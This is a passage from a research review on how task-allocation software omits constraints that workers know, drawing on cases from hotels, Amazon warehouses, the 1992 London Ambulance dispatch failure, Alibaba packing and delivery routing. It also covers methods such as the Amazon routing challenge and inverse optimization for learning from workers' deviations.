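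Other gaps concern relations between colleagues. A housekeeper named Yuki thought that a houseman (a worker who carries linen and handles guests' requests) should have taken a microwave down from her floor. She asked him about it in the cafeteria without success, but was annoyed at the idea of having to file a request in the app. The menu had no entry for microwaves, and the app alerts a supervisor if a request goes unanswered. Spektor and colleagues suggest that filing it might have felt like informing on a colleague. Yuki depends on housemen for help with her worst rooms, and while the app can assign the job to the houseman, it cannot represent the goodwill she would lose by using it.

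The app's records also don't describe the work reliably. Housekeepers laughed when the researchers asked whether they sometimes clean several rooms and mark them all finished later. If guests have wrecked a room, a houseman or manager comes to help, but managers don't enter the change in credits at the time. Anyone who used these records to estimate how long rooms take to clean would get some estimates wrong.

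The visit lasted only three days, and many of the interviews were ten-minute group conversations in English, which favoured the more fluent speakers. The project was a collaboration with UNITE HERE, the national hotel workers' union. Ben Begleiter, one of the project's co-authors, works for the union and is also a source for Proof News, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Hotels configure the same app differently, and the effects may vary with the kind of work. *From Rhythms to Stop, Drop and Roll* (2025), a conference paper on housekeeping, proposes that the effect on workers' discretion depends on at what point the software enters the work, how uncertain the tasks are and how often they come up.

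### Drivers and warehouse workers

Some of the clearest examples of task allocators omitting what workers know come from Sweden. For *Algorithmic Management*, Håkansta, Lind and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people in transport, retail and warehousing. Five worked full-time for trade unions, and nearly all the others were union representatives at their workplaces. One taxi driver, who takes schoolchildren and passengers with special needs on pre-booked rides, said the scheduling system allowed 12 minutes for a journey that includes a ferry, although the real time depends on when the ferry comes. A lorry driver's system set compulsory delivery times even when the driver knew from experience that the customer's site would be closed.

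The same taxi driver described a schedule with no room for toilet breaks. The municipality that buys the rides pays for vehicle hours, and its software plans for vehicles. A driver who needs a toilet has to phone the municipality's traffic planners, who may tell the driver to wait until after the next ride.

These drivers had noticed the problems and could explain them in a sentence, but they struggled to get the information to anyone who could change the model. The software belonged to the municipality, which was their employer's customer. Drivers were supposed to report problems to the employer, which had little reason to annoy the municipality. As one driver put it, "one does not bite the hand that feeds one." A technique for drawing out workers' knowledge would have been little use here without a way to pass on the results.

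Håkansta and colleagues also found software that took such conditions into account. At a furniture store, the program that assigns workers items to collect could make the job physically easier when it allowed for the items' weight and height, especially if managers could adjust the load for individuals. A similar condition is easy to miss. At a grocery warehouse, workers typically spent four hours picking goods at a fixed station and then four hours restocking. Although the task changed, one worker said that both jobs used the same muscles and so gave them no rest.

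*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports a two-year ethnography of workers in Amazon's fulfilment centres, the warehouses that ship its orders. Cheon did the fieldwork mostly online, reading two Reddit forums and a Discord channel run by workers. She also interviewed 16 workers from 16 centres in 12 US states, for an average of 81 minutes each. Software gives each picker a path through the shelves, and a tracking system counts the items the picker scans per hour, which workers call their "rate". According to the forums, the standard for a new picker is over 200 an hour, rising to 420 in peak season, and falling short can lead to dismissal.

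Workers know many things that the rate leaves out. A path may be too spread out for anyone to make the rate. A popcorn machine takes longer to handle than a chocolate bar, but both count as one item. When a conveyor stops, the missed targets still count against the worker. Some jobs, such as restocking packing stations or training a new colleague, involve no scanning. One worker who trains others has to enter a code by hand, or the system would show her doing nothing.

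Workers use this knowledge in what they call "tricks". Some pickers who are given a spread-out path log out of the scanner and wait five minutes for the system to give the path to somebody else. When they log in again, they usually get a better one. Others pick a large batch of chocolate bars first, which raises their rate enough to leave time for the popcorn machine. A worker with ten copies of a book to shelve may scan one copy and the shelf ten times, then put all ten away together. These deviations contain information about the work, but they also distort the data. For the books, the system records ten very fast placements. Logging out also leaves another picker with the spread-out path.

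Workers have good reasons not to tell Amazon any of this. The tricks protect their jobs, and Cheon and Erickson acknowledge that the company could change its systems to prevent them. The researchers expect that their interviewees kept some tricks from them too. Many of the people Cheon approached refused to talk, often because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or didn't believe that she was independent of Amazon. When workers do explain something to managers, it tends to be to excuse a particular gap in their activity. If the scanner shows several minutes without activity, the worker has to account for them, and the manager decides whether to clear the record. This may save the worker from a warning, but nothing in the interviews suggests that it leads to a better path or a fairer rate.

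Cheon had no access to the warehouses, so the study relies on what workers said. Their explanations of the software are partly guesswork, since Amazon doesn't tell them how it works. People who seek advice on forums may also struggle more with their rate than their colleagues do. The study is better evidence of what workers hide, and why, than of how often the software gives them an unworkable path.

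### The London Ambulance Service, 1992

At 7 a.m. on 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began relying on software to choose ambulances for the whole city, but by the following afternoon people were choosing them again. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) is the work of the head of another ambulance service, a computer auditor and a former chief conciliator of industrial disputes. They took evidence in confidence and examined the project's papers.

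Under the old manual system, control-room staff recorded each emergency call on a form and chose an ambulance using radio reports and notes about each vehicle. Ambulance stations and crews could decide among themselves who went. The new software proposed the nearest available ambulance. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the person who answered the call could send it without involving anyone else.

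This plan conflicted with several things that crews knew. Crews sometimes took a different vehicle from the one allocated, and the software then produced an exception message that somebody had to clear by hand. They worked better near their home station, where they knew the streets and didn't have far to go at the end of a shift, but the software ignored home stations and sent them further and further away. It also needed almost perfect information about where every ambulance was and whether it was free. Crews in the middle of an emergency didn't always press the right status button, and radio black spots blocked some of the reports they did send.

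In the months before October, control-room staff had made up for such errors by keeping paper copies, updating vehicles' status themselves and overriding poor proposals. For the launch, managers took away the paper, rearranged the room, separated the staff who chose ambulances from the radio operators, and told everyone to keep voice contact to a minimum. They probably didn't realize how much the old arrangement had depended on colleagues sitting together and sorting out problems as they arose.

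The errors then made one another worse. As the software lost track of more vehicles, it proposed ambulances that were too far away or sent several to one incident. Exception messages piled up and slowed the system. People still waiting called again, and the average time a call rang before anyone answered peaked at about ten minutes. There were no more emergencies than usual on those two days. The press reported that patients had died because of the delays, but according to South West Thames Regional Health Authority, no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death.

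Missing knowledge was only one cause of the failure. The software launched with 81 known faults, two of them severe, and nobody had tested the whole system under a full load. Still, the investigators concluded that on those two days the computer "did what it had been designed to do". It crashed on 4 November because of an unrelated programming error.

Crews had played little part in the design and had little say in the new working methods that accompanied the specification. A contract analyst did most of the work on the specification, with help from the systems manager, who had spent his career in the ambulance service. A control room manager was on the project team. Managers invited union representatives to take part, but relations were poor and the unions were at first reluctant to involve their members. After the service abandoned automatic allocation on 27 October, stations could again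 decide which ambulance to send, and this worked reasonably well until the system crashed.

### Types of missing constraint

The omissions in these cases fall into seven types.

| What the model lacked | Examples |
|---|---|
| Travel between tasks | Moving a cart between hotel floors; a ferry crossing; a spread-out path through a warehouse |
| Condition of the item | Glitter in a hotel carpet; a bulky popcorn machine |
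| Other people's timetables | A guest who has just gone out; a customer's site that is closed |
| Needs of the body | Toilet breaks; two jobs in a row that use the same muscles |
| Work that the system doesn't count | Training a colleague; restocking a packing station |
| Arrangements among staff | Which ambulance crew goes; who takes the microwave downstairs |
| Reliability of reports | Status buttons that busy crews don't press; rooms marked as finished in batches |

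How well an interview before launch can uncover a constraint depends on how often the missing information changes. A ferry timetable or the time to move a cart between floors stays much the same for months, so one good conversation could supply it. But whether a particular room has glitter in it can change daily. An interview can establish that rooms vary in dirtiness, but the allocator then needs a daily report from someone who has seen the room, or a rule that lets the housekeeper adjust the plan.

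Most of the examples are facts that workers can put into a sentence, partly because interviews collect what people can say. The clearest exception is Dana's way of balancing workloads, which the researchers saw by watching her. Rules that workers follow without being able to state them may be much more common than the table suggests.

The cases can't show how common any of these omissions are. Amadeus said in 2021 that more than 70% of global hotel brands used some part of its HotSOS range, but the two press investigations quote six housekeepers. Reporters visited hotels where people were complaining, and the London inquiry was held because the system failed. To estimate a rate, someone would have to take a sample of plans, including ones from workplaces with no dispute, and count how many broke a condition that mattered.

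It is also hard to say whether asking workers earlier would have revealed the omissions, because none of these studies questioned workers before launch and then compared their answers with what went wrong. In Philadelphia it probably would have, since Payne's morning routine was years old and she could explain it easily. It seems less likely to have revealed the zigzagging in Las Vegas, because housekeepers with paper lists worked their way down a corridor and had no reason to mention that a plan shouldn't send them back and forth between floors. They could describe the problem well in 2019, but by then they had experienced it. A shadow run might have revealed it sooner, since a housekeeper shown a list that jumps between floors would probably object at once.

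The London ambulance service learned about one of the problems in advance. It introduced the system in stages during the first nine months of 1992, while people still chose most of the ambulances, and found that the software worked badly when a crew took a different vehicle. Managers also knew that stations liked to decide for themselves whom to send. They considered the practice outmoded and expected the software to end it, a hope that South West Thames Regional Health Authority calls "misguided or naive". Don Page, who led the inquiry, criticized managers in a radio interview for not listening to what staff had observed, according to the archive summary in Learning on Screen's *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993).

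## Field data on workers who depart from instructions

The accounts from hotels, warehouses and ambulances come largely from people with complaints. Company records cover everyone, so they better show how often workers depart from an allocator's instructions, but they seldom include the reason. A driver who leaves a stop until later may know that the shop is closed until ten, which is an omitted constraint, or may simply have misread the list or always driven the round in that order.

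### Packing orders at Alibaba

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouses of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, where an algorithm tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. The algorithm focuses on filling the boxes' volume. Packers deviated from its instructions on 5.8% of packages, typically by switching to a larger box, and these deviations slowed packing.

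Sun and colleagues divide the deviations into two types. In an information deviation, the worker knows more than the algorithm and so has a better solution. For example, a packer might see that a rigid poster tube is too long for a box that has enough volume. In a complexity deviation, the worker can't or won't carry out the instruction exactly. For example, twelve items might fit into a small box in only one arrangement, and finding it might take longer than fetching a larger box.

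Both types can reveal a gap in the model. The poster tube case shows that the model needs a constraint on shape. The twelve items do fit, so the prescribed plan is feasible, but an objective based on volume leaves out the packer's time. A company that dismissed complexity deviations because the worker could have followed the plan would never notice that omission.

Sun and colleagues propose using a machine-learning model to predict which packages a packer is likely to move to a larger box, and adjusting the instructions for these "targeted" packages in advance. This doesn't require knowing why packers deviate. To test the new algorithm, the researchers randomly assigned orders to it or to Alibaba's original one. The experiment covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018, according to an earlier abstract by the same team (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues). Packers switched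 to a larger box for 23.8% of targeted packages with the new algorithm, compared with 29.5% with the original, and the average packing time for targeted packages was 4.5% lower.

Each order was randomly assigned to an algorithm, so easier orders or faster packers are unlikely to explain the difference. The new algorithm wastes some cardboard, because packers would have accepted the original, smaller box for about 70% of the packages it targeted. According to WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020), a summary from a business school involved in the research, the firm may spend more on boxes but saves more by avoiding delays.

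The method is limited as a way of finding omitted constraints because it predicts that a packer will reject a box but doesn't produce a rule that anyone could check. If somebody recorded that the poster tube doesn't bend, the algorithm could choose a long, thin box instead of just a larger one.

### Delivery routes

Delivery drivers seem to deviate much more often than packers. *Learning from Route Plan Deviation in Last-Mile Delivery* (Li and Phillips, 2018), an MIT project, compared the planned and actual order of stops on 55,525 routes that a large soft-drinks company drove in a year. Drivers changed the order on 75.1% of the routes (45.8% in Mexico and 79.8% in the United States). This figure counts routes, though later papers sometimes cite it as three in four deliveries, and it treats a route with two stops swapped the same as one driven in reverse order. Li and Phillips also discarded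 depots and months with no recorded deviations, because they suspected recording errors. If some of those drivers did follow the plan, 75.1% is too high.

Li and Phillips conclude that the deviations add no economic value. Measured in straight lines between stops, the deviating routes were 2.6% longer than planned overall, 12.1% longer in Mexico and 1.7% longer in the United States. But distance alone can't show whether the deviations add value, because a detour to reach a shop during its receiving hours lengthens the route but may prevent a failed delivery. On the average US route of 107 km, 1.7% is less than 2 km, which would be worth driving to save one delivery.

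Customers' postcodes were among the most useful variables for predicting deviations. This could be because some streets or towns have conditions that the plan leaves out, but postcodes could equally reflect the habits of a local depot. In the United States the models predicted 84% of routes correctly, only slightly better than the 80% achieved by guessing that every driver would deviate. *Predicting Last-Mile Delivery Route Deviations Using Machine Learning* (2025) used neural networks on more than 20,000 routes and improved accuracy by 19% over existing methods. Better predictions can help a dispatcher choose which routes to look into, but somebody still has to find out what the driver knew.

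The largest of these datasets comes from Shanghai, where the couriers' choices look much worse. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, used records of 1.4 million deliveries over six months for Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics arm. They didn't know what navigation tools the couriers had, so they worked out their own recommendations. They trained a model to predict travel times between stops and, before each trip, computed the fastest order for the remaining stops. The final analysis covers 54,390 routes with 3 to 19 stops. Couriers went to the computed next stop 47% of the time. The rate was 65% with two packages left, when choosing at random would give 50%, and less than 30% with 14 or more.

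To see what guided the couriers, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul estimated the probability of going next to stop $j$. Leaving out a tiny effect for stops on the left, the result was

$$P(j) \propto \exp\!\left(0.50\,O_j - 1.27\,D_j - 0.32\,T_j + 0.39\,E_j\right).$$

Here $O_j$ is 1 if stop $j$ comes next on the computed route and 0 otherwise. $D_j$ and $T_j$ are the logarithms of the distance and predicted time to the stop, and $E_j$ is 1 if the stop lies on the outer edge of the remaining area. Distance mattered most. Other things being equal, couriers chose a stop 1% further away about 1.3% less often. If the computed next stop was more than about 37% further away in both distance and time than an alternative, they were more likely to choose the alternative.

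This preference for nearby stops seems to have made routes slower. According to the model's predictions, the couriers' median route took 54% longer than the computed one, and only 6.2% of their routes were at least as fast. In practice, the median route took 51% longer than the model predicted for it. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul infer that the couriers had no better information about traffic, because couriers avoiding traffic jams missing from the model should have finished sooner than predicted.

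Couriers with 11 days or less in the job chose routes with predicted times that averaged 125% above the optimum, compared with 83% for more experienced couriers. But the medians were almost identical, at 55% and 54%, so the difference in averages comes mainly from a minority of very slow routes. The 11-day cutoff also means that the "experienced" group includes people in their third week.

The calculation probably overstates what the couriers lost. Nobody drove the computed routes, so their times are predictions, and choosing the route with the shortest predicted time favours trips whose time the model has underestimated. The data also lack information about packages and customers. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul mention that couriers may avoid streets near schools in the morning, or visit offices when someone is there to take a parcel. A courier who did either would look inefficient in this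 analysis.

### Comparing overrides with obedience

Whether a deviation helped depends on what would have happened if the worker had followed the instruction, which ordinary records can't show. Suppose that 90 of 100 orders fit the prescribed box and take 60 seconds to pack. The other ten barely fit, and take 120 seconds in the prescribed box or 90 in a larger one. If packers switch boxes for all ten, the records will show 90 seconds for orders with a deviation and 60 for the rest. Comparing the two groups would suggest that each deviation wastes 30 seconds, when it saves 30 compared with packing the same order in the prescribed box.

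One way around this is to randomize when the human's decision takes effect. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, report such an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. A data-driven tool flagged parts for removal from particular stores, and merchants could override it to keep a part on sale. For each part, the retailer followed the tool in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchant in the other 85%. The main analysis covered 4,397 parts and more than half a million part-store combinations. Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

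For parts in the growth stage of their life cycle, however, the overrides raised profits. The losses came from mature and declining parts. This is probably because the tool has little sales history for a new part, while a merchant may know that the cars that need it are reaching the age for repairs. If the retailer had looked only at the overall result and abolished overrides, it would have earned less on new parts. Deviations from a task allocator may also need to be analyzed by category, for instance by separating new routes from familiar ones.

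Overall results can hide differences between people too. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares judges' bail decisions with a predictive algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Some evidence suggests that these judges made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to striking events.

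Some deviations have led to better models. In their review of earlier research, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul describe a 2010 study by van Donselaar and colleagues in which staff changed the order quantities that software recommended. The changes reflected operational factors missing from the algorithm, which the researchers proposed adding. In a field experiment by Kawaguchi, staff who stocked vending machines often ignored an algorithm's advice on products without doing any worse. They followed it more often once it took their beliefs into account.

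IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a Business Insider investigation, describes an Amazon pilot of software that decides where warehouse staff should work. Some managers ignored the software or asked engineers to switch it off. They complained that it cut staff after brief dips in package volume, moved people away from urgent work and prevented managers from reassigning idle workers. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* adds that managers worried about having too few people for their own area to stay productive. Internal documents also mention managers who hid working hours by editing time records. The overrides therefore seem to reflect both facts about the work and managers' interest in keeping their staff.

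BloombergQuint reported that an earlier Amazon staffing tool, AutoFlow, also overreacted to small changes at first. When one warehouse began relying on it in 2019, Amazon told managers mostly not to intervene, so that the developers could learn from its failures. Shobe, who ran the shipping department there, thought his team would have done better than the software.

Amazon's planning documents for the new software list enforcement as a goal for 2026 and count fewer manual interventions as a success. According to the documents, the algorithm's accuracy can't really be measured without enforcement. The packing example partly supports this, but enforcing every recommendation would also remove the overrides that could reveal what the software lacks. The car-parts retailer's approach, enforcing recommendations in a random sample of cases, would allow a comparison while keeping the overrides in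 the other cases, though it would be a bad idea where a wrong instruction could injure someone. An Amazon spokesperson said that the complaints came from a few managers early in the pilot and don't reflect the current software, that managers still make the final staffing decisions, and that the company is refining the system in response to feedback.

### A test for informative deviations

A deviation is a good candidate for a new constraint if it recurs, experienced workers share it, it is associated with better outcomes, and workers can explain it when shown it. Any one of these signs can be misleading, so it is safer to look for all four.

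Recurrence helps to rule out slips and accidents, because a driver is unlikely to misread the same line of the list every Thursday. In a large dataset, though, some patterns recur by chance. If a company visits each of 1,000 shops 20 times, and drivers make a quarter of the visits out of order for reasons that have nothing to do with the shop, about 14 shops will have ten or more deviations. Habit and overload can also produce regular patterns. At the fashion chain Zara, according to the business school IESE, most managers were more likely to depart from recommended prices when they had too many to check. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who constantly put off orders that software recommended, and links such behaviour to bias. But a genuine constraint, such as a road that floods twice a year, may rarely recur.

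If many experienced workers make the same change, it is less likely to be one person's whim. Dieter, Caron and Schryen, in *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing* (2023), argue that drivers deviate in consistent ways because they share knowledge of local conditions, whereas their personal preferences differ. They acknowledge that this is an assumption unless someone knows the drivers' reasons. The Shanghai couriers are a difficult case for this assumption because, as a group, they preferred nearby stops, even though this apparently took more time. Konovalenko and Iversen, in *Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset* (2024), published planned and actual stop sequences with an identifier for each driver, so analysts can at least check whether different drivers make the same change.

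Experienced workers' deviations do not always improve performance. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite a study by Ibanez and colleagues of radiologists who departed from their assigned sequence of cases by putting quick ones first and grouping similar ones, which lowered their productivity. More experienced radiologists deviated more but were still more productive than less experienced ones, so a modeller who copied the best radiologists' order might copy a habit that slowed them down. Looking for deviations that workers share can also miss what only one person knows, such as the quirks of an island that a single driver serves.

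Better outcomes are strong evidence that a worker was right to deviate when a fair comparison is possible, but the company may not measure the outcome the worker was protecting. A housekeeper who does two light rooms between heavy ones may look slower in the app but have a healthier back. Some deviations look good only because they shift the burden to someone else, as when Amazon pickers log out to avoid a spread-out path.

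A worker's explanation is useful mainly because it gives the modeller something to check. If drivers say that a shop refuses deliveries before ten, the modeller should count failed deliveries before ten, and route length hardly matters. But explanations given afterwards can be too tidy, as Suchman argued, and workers may be unable or unwilling to state a sound rule. A missing explanation should therefore count against a suspected constraint much less than an explanation that the records contradict.

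Even a true explanation may not belong in the model. One Amazon manager asked whether the software took into account that Henry, 6 feet 3 inches tall and 250 pounds, was far better at catching up on a backlog than Henrietta, under 5 feet tall and 67 years old. The difference may well have been real, but a constraint based on age or size would discriminate against Henrietta and give Henry the hardest work every time.

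The four signs differ in how much work they take to check. A company can easily find recurring and shared deviations in its records, and use them to choose a few cases to show to workers. Asking workers for explanations before comparing outcomes makes sense because the company can use the explanations to decide which outcomes to compare.

Workers can deviate from instructions only once an allocator is issuing them, and by then an omitted constraint may already have caused a missed delivery or an injury. A shadow run can supply similar evidence earlier. The Shanghai study calculated its routes after the couriers had finished, which suggests that a company could also compare past work with an allocator's plans before launch, much as Amazon has tried to learn from its drivers' routes. Such a comparison would miss many complexity deviations, because records of past work can't show which instructions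 workers would find too awkward to follow.

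## Learning from routes and schedules that experienced workers completed

A company that has records of its workers' routes or rosters can build new plans from them, as well as compare them with an allocator's plans. In the four-room example, old records might show that housekeepers nearly always finished one floor before starting the other. Software that copied this pattern would arrive at the 132-minute order without anyone mentioning the lift. This approach is attractive for knowledge that workers can't put into words, because it relies on what they did.

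### The Amazon routing challenge

In 2021, Amazon and MIT's Center for Transportation & Logistics ran the best-known trial of the idea, a competition to predict the order in which an experienced driver would visit a given set of stops. Amazon Science's announcement, *Amazon, MIT team up to add driver know-how to delivery-routing models*, explained that drivers often depart from computed routes because they know where to park, when traffic is bad and which stops go together. According to MIT News, 229 teams formed to compete for $175,000 in prizes.

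*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which consisted of routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 in five US metropolitan areas. Contestants received 6,112 routes for training, and Amazon tested their programs on another 3,072. Training routes averaged 148 stops. For each stop, contestants had an approximate location, the package sizes, any delivery window, the estimated travel time to every other stop on the route and a code for the planning zone. Amazon also labelled each training route as high, medium or low quality, using measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. All the test routes were high quality.

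The score measured how far a program's sequence $B$ was from the driver's sequence $A$:

$$\text{score}(A,B) = SD(A,B) \cdot \frac{ERP_{norm}(A,B)}{ERP_e(A,B)}.$$

$SD$ measures how much the order of the stops differs, regardless of distance. The fraction is the average normalized travel time of the edits that turn one sequence into the other. Swapping two neighbouring houses therefore raises the score only a little, while visiting distant neighbourhoods in the wrong order raises it a lot. A perfect match scores 0. A program got no credit for finding a faster route than the driver's or for arriving on time.

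*Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2022) compared the drivers' tours with the fastest tours it computed for 1,107 high-quality training routes without failed deliveries. By Amazon's travel times, the drivers' tours took 12.9% longer on average, or about 204 minutes instead of 181.

### How the winning program worked

Cook, Held and Helsgaun won the $100,000 first prize. They worked out rules by studying past routes and added them in stages. Their program repeatedly cuts a tour in three or four places and rejoins the pieces in a different order. It accepts a change only if the tour gets shorter and the total penalty for broken rules does not rise.

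| Method | Average score on the 1,107 routes |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.915 |
| Shortest tour | 0.070 |
| Stops grouped by zone | 0.049 |
| Zone order taken from a past route | 0.033 |
| Zones also collected into larger groups | 0.027 |
| Zones also sorted within each group | 0.020 |

The team based its first rule on drivers' tendency to finish one zone before starting the next. A route had about 20 zones, with roughly seven stops in each. The team added a large constant to the travel time between stops in different zones, so the program crossed between zones as rarely as possible.

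This still left the order of the zones to chance. On one route, the driver worked from south-west to north-east, while the shortest grouped tour ran the opposite way. To predict the order, the program looks for a past route from the same depot that shares many zones with the new one, and counts a high-quality route double. If the driver on that route finished zone $a$ and then moved on to zone $b$, the program penalizes the new tour for visiting $b$ before $a$. If the driver went back and forth between two zones, the program infers no order for them. Combining several past routes didn't improve on using a single one.

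The remaining rules came from the zone codes. A code such as A-2.1D has four parts, and drivers tended to finish the zones that differed only in the second number before changing the final letter. They also tended to take the zones in numerical order, upwards in one group and downwards in the next. One driver visited A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, followed by A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C. Sorting the zones this way lowered the score to 0.020.

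On the hidden test routes, an earlier version of the program scored 0.0248, ahead of the runners-up at 0.0353. This is a fairer measure than the 0.020 on the 1,107 routes, because those were among the training routes that the team had searched for patterns. The three best teams all used traditional optimization with stops grouped by zone, although Amazon had hoped for machine-learning methods that would beat traditional optimization. The winners needed only 109 seconds of the 12 hours allowed for learning from the training data.

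### Drivers' knowledge or Amazon's zoning

Amazon created the zones, and the drivers were adjusting tours that Amazon had already computed, so much of the pattern the winners recovered may come from Amazon's own planning.

The winning team's web page, JPT Optimization, describes how the zones affect drivers' work. The zone codes appear on package stickers and on a sheet that drivers receive at the depot, which lists each code next to a bag in the van. The team guesses that each bag holds the packages for one zone. If so, a driver who finishes a zone can fold away the empty bag, while one who jumps between zones has to search through several bags. The zone rule is therefore probably a real constraint that a model based on travel time leaves out, but Amazon could have written it down without studying drivers.

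Average travel times on the same web page allow an estimate of where the drivers' extra 1,397 seconds came from. Grouping the stops by zone adds 382 seconds to the fastest tour, and following the driver's order of zones adds another 490. The other 525 seconds, or 38%, come from the order of stops within zones and from leaving a zone and returning to it. Knowledge of parking or awkward streets would probably show up mostly in these 525 seconds.

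But the score hardly measured that part. Tours that copy the driver's order of zones and otherwise minimize travel time score about 0.005, so copying the zone order closes about 93% of the gap in score between the shortest tour and a perfect match. Contestants also had little chance to learn about particular streets, because Amazon had blurred the locations for privacy and few houses appeared on more than one route.

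Cook and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell how far their method recovers drivers' behaviour and how far it recovers "just the Amazon planning process". They write that settling this would require the tours that Amazon proposed to the drivers. Amazon has those tours, and any company using its own records would have the equivalent. Either could train a program on only the changes that drivers made.

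### Inverse optimization

Inverse optimization starts with plans that people chose and looks for costs that would make those plans the best, whereas an ordinary allocator looks for the best plan under given costs. Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, applied this method to the Amazon data after the competition.

For day $i$, let $F_i$ be the set of feasible routes and $\hat x_i$ the route the driver took. Let $\theta$ be a list of unknown costs, one for each leg between two places. The ideal is to find costs with

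$$\hat x_i \in \arg\min_{x \in F_i} \theta^\top x \quad \text{for every day } i.$$

Real drivers are rarely consistent enough for this, so the method looks for costs that come close. It measures the error on each day by the suboptimality loss, which is how much more the driver's route costs than the cheapest feasible route when both are priced at the guessed costs:

$$\ell_i(\theta) = \theta^\top \hat x_i - \min_{x \in F_i} \theta^\top x.$$

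The loss is zero if no feasible route has a lower cost than the driver's. Setting the cost of every leg to zero would therefore also give zero loss, without explaining the driver's choice. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues avoid this with a loss that is zero only if every other route costs more than the driver's by a margin that grows with the number of legs that differ.

An invented example with three stops shows a simplified version of the procedure. The depot is equally far from A, B and C, so only the two legs between the stops matter. The first guess at each leg's penalty is its travel time, which is 4 minutes for A–B, 5 for B–C and 7 for A–C in either direction. The driver visits A, then C, then B.

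| Order of stops | Cost at first | After one correction | After two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| A, C, B (the driver's) | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 11 | 11 | 11 |

At first the driver's route costs 12 and the cheapest route costs 9, so the loss is 3. The driver's route uses leg A–C where the cheapest route uses A–B, so the procedure lowers the cost of A–C by 1 and raises the cost of A–B by 1. The loss falls to 1, and a second correction of the same size brings it to 0. A–B now costs 6 and A–C costs 5, and the driver's route is the cheapest.

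Now suppose the driver left B until last because B is a shop that opens at ten. The procedure has recorded the opening time as a high penalty on the leg between A and B. On an afternoon round, when the shop is open, the allocator would still avoid that leg needlessly. On a morning round, it might reverse the route and send the driver to B first, since the penalty is the same in both directions.

This mistake is possible because inverse optimization, as Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues set it up, assumes that the constraints are known and only the costs are unknown. That assumption is false when a workplace constraint has been left out. The method may still produce good routes, but it has to represent the missing constraint as a cost, and learning the constraint itself requires a different method.

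For the Amazon data, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues treated each zone as a single place and learned the costs of moving between zones. A general version of the method scored 0.0535 on the test routes, which would have put it 11th among the 48 finalists they list. They then tailored the learning algorithm to routing and added penalties for departing from patterns that people had spotted by reading Amazon's zone codes. Both changes contributed to an improved score of 0.0302, second only to the winning entry.

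*A Contextual Framework for Learning Routing Experiences in Last-mile Delivery* (Sun and Arslan, 2024) later found even more clearly that learning from the data was not enough by itself. It compared costs learned purely from past routes with a few simple rules about zones. On routes held back from training, the learned costs scored 0.0575 and the rules 0.0386, where lower is better. The learned costs did badly because they contained no information about moves between zones that had never appeared in the training data. Combining the two, with learned costs where there was data and rules everywhere else, gave a score of 0.0299.

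Sun and Arslan also found that adding medium- and low-quality routes to the training data did not make the predictions worse. It should have if the quality labels had identified drivers with special knowledge of the best sequence. One possible explanation is that good and bad routes mostly followed the same order of zones, which came from Amazon.

The conference abstract *Generating Practical Last-Mile Delivery Routes Using a Data-Informed Insertion Heuristic* uses the labels in a more promising way. Its model learns to predict which routes Amazon would rate highly, then helps build new ones. Besides travel time, sharp turns, backtracking and the timing of visits to neighbourhoods affected a route's quality. A driver could confirm or dispute a finding about sharp turns much more easily than a table of costs between zones.

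### Apprenticeship scheduling

Much allocation happens one decision at a time. On a hospital labour ward, a nurse in charge (the resource nurse) assigns each arriving patient a bed and a nurse. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to learn such decisions by observing them.

Suppose three patients are waiting and the resource nurse gives a bed to patient 1. This shows that she put patient 1 ahead of patients 2 and 3, but not how she would rank 2 against 3. The method describes each option $i$ by a list of features $\gamma_i$, such as the stage of labour or how busy a nurse is, and turns the decision into pairs of training examples. For patients 1 and 2, the difference $\gamma_1 - \gamma_2$ gets the label 1, for "chosen first", and $\gamma_2 - \gamma_1$ gets the label 0. The comparison with patient 3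 produces another pair. Each example also includes features of the whole situation, such as the share of staff who are idle.

From many such examples, a classifier $f(i,j)$ learns to predict whether option $i$ should come before option $j$. Faced with a new decision, the program picks the option that does best against all the others:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \sum_j f(i,j).$$

A second classifier predicts whether to act on that choice now or wait. The nurse never has to rank anything because the comparisons come from her ordinary decisions. The developers still need someone to list the relevant features. Gombolay and colleagues consider this reasonable, citing earlier research in which experts were good at naming the factors they consider but struggled to describe how they weigh them.

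They tested the method with a simulation of a labour ward that they had built with a Boston hospital. Seven resource nurses used it for two and a half hours in total, covering 60 simulated hours and more than 3,000 decisions. The trained program then advised 15 other nurses on where to put each new patient and who should care for her. Each nurse received the program's best advice in one trial and deliberately bad advice, the option it ranked lowest, in the other. The nurses accepted 114 of the 129 good recommendations (88%) and rejected 112 of the 127 bad ones (88%).

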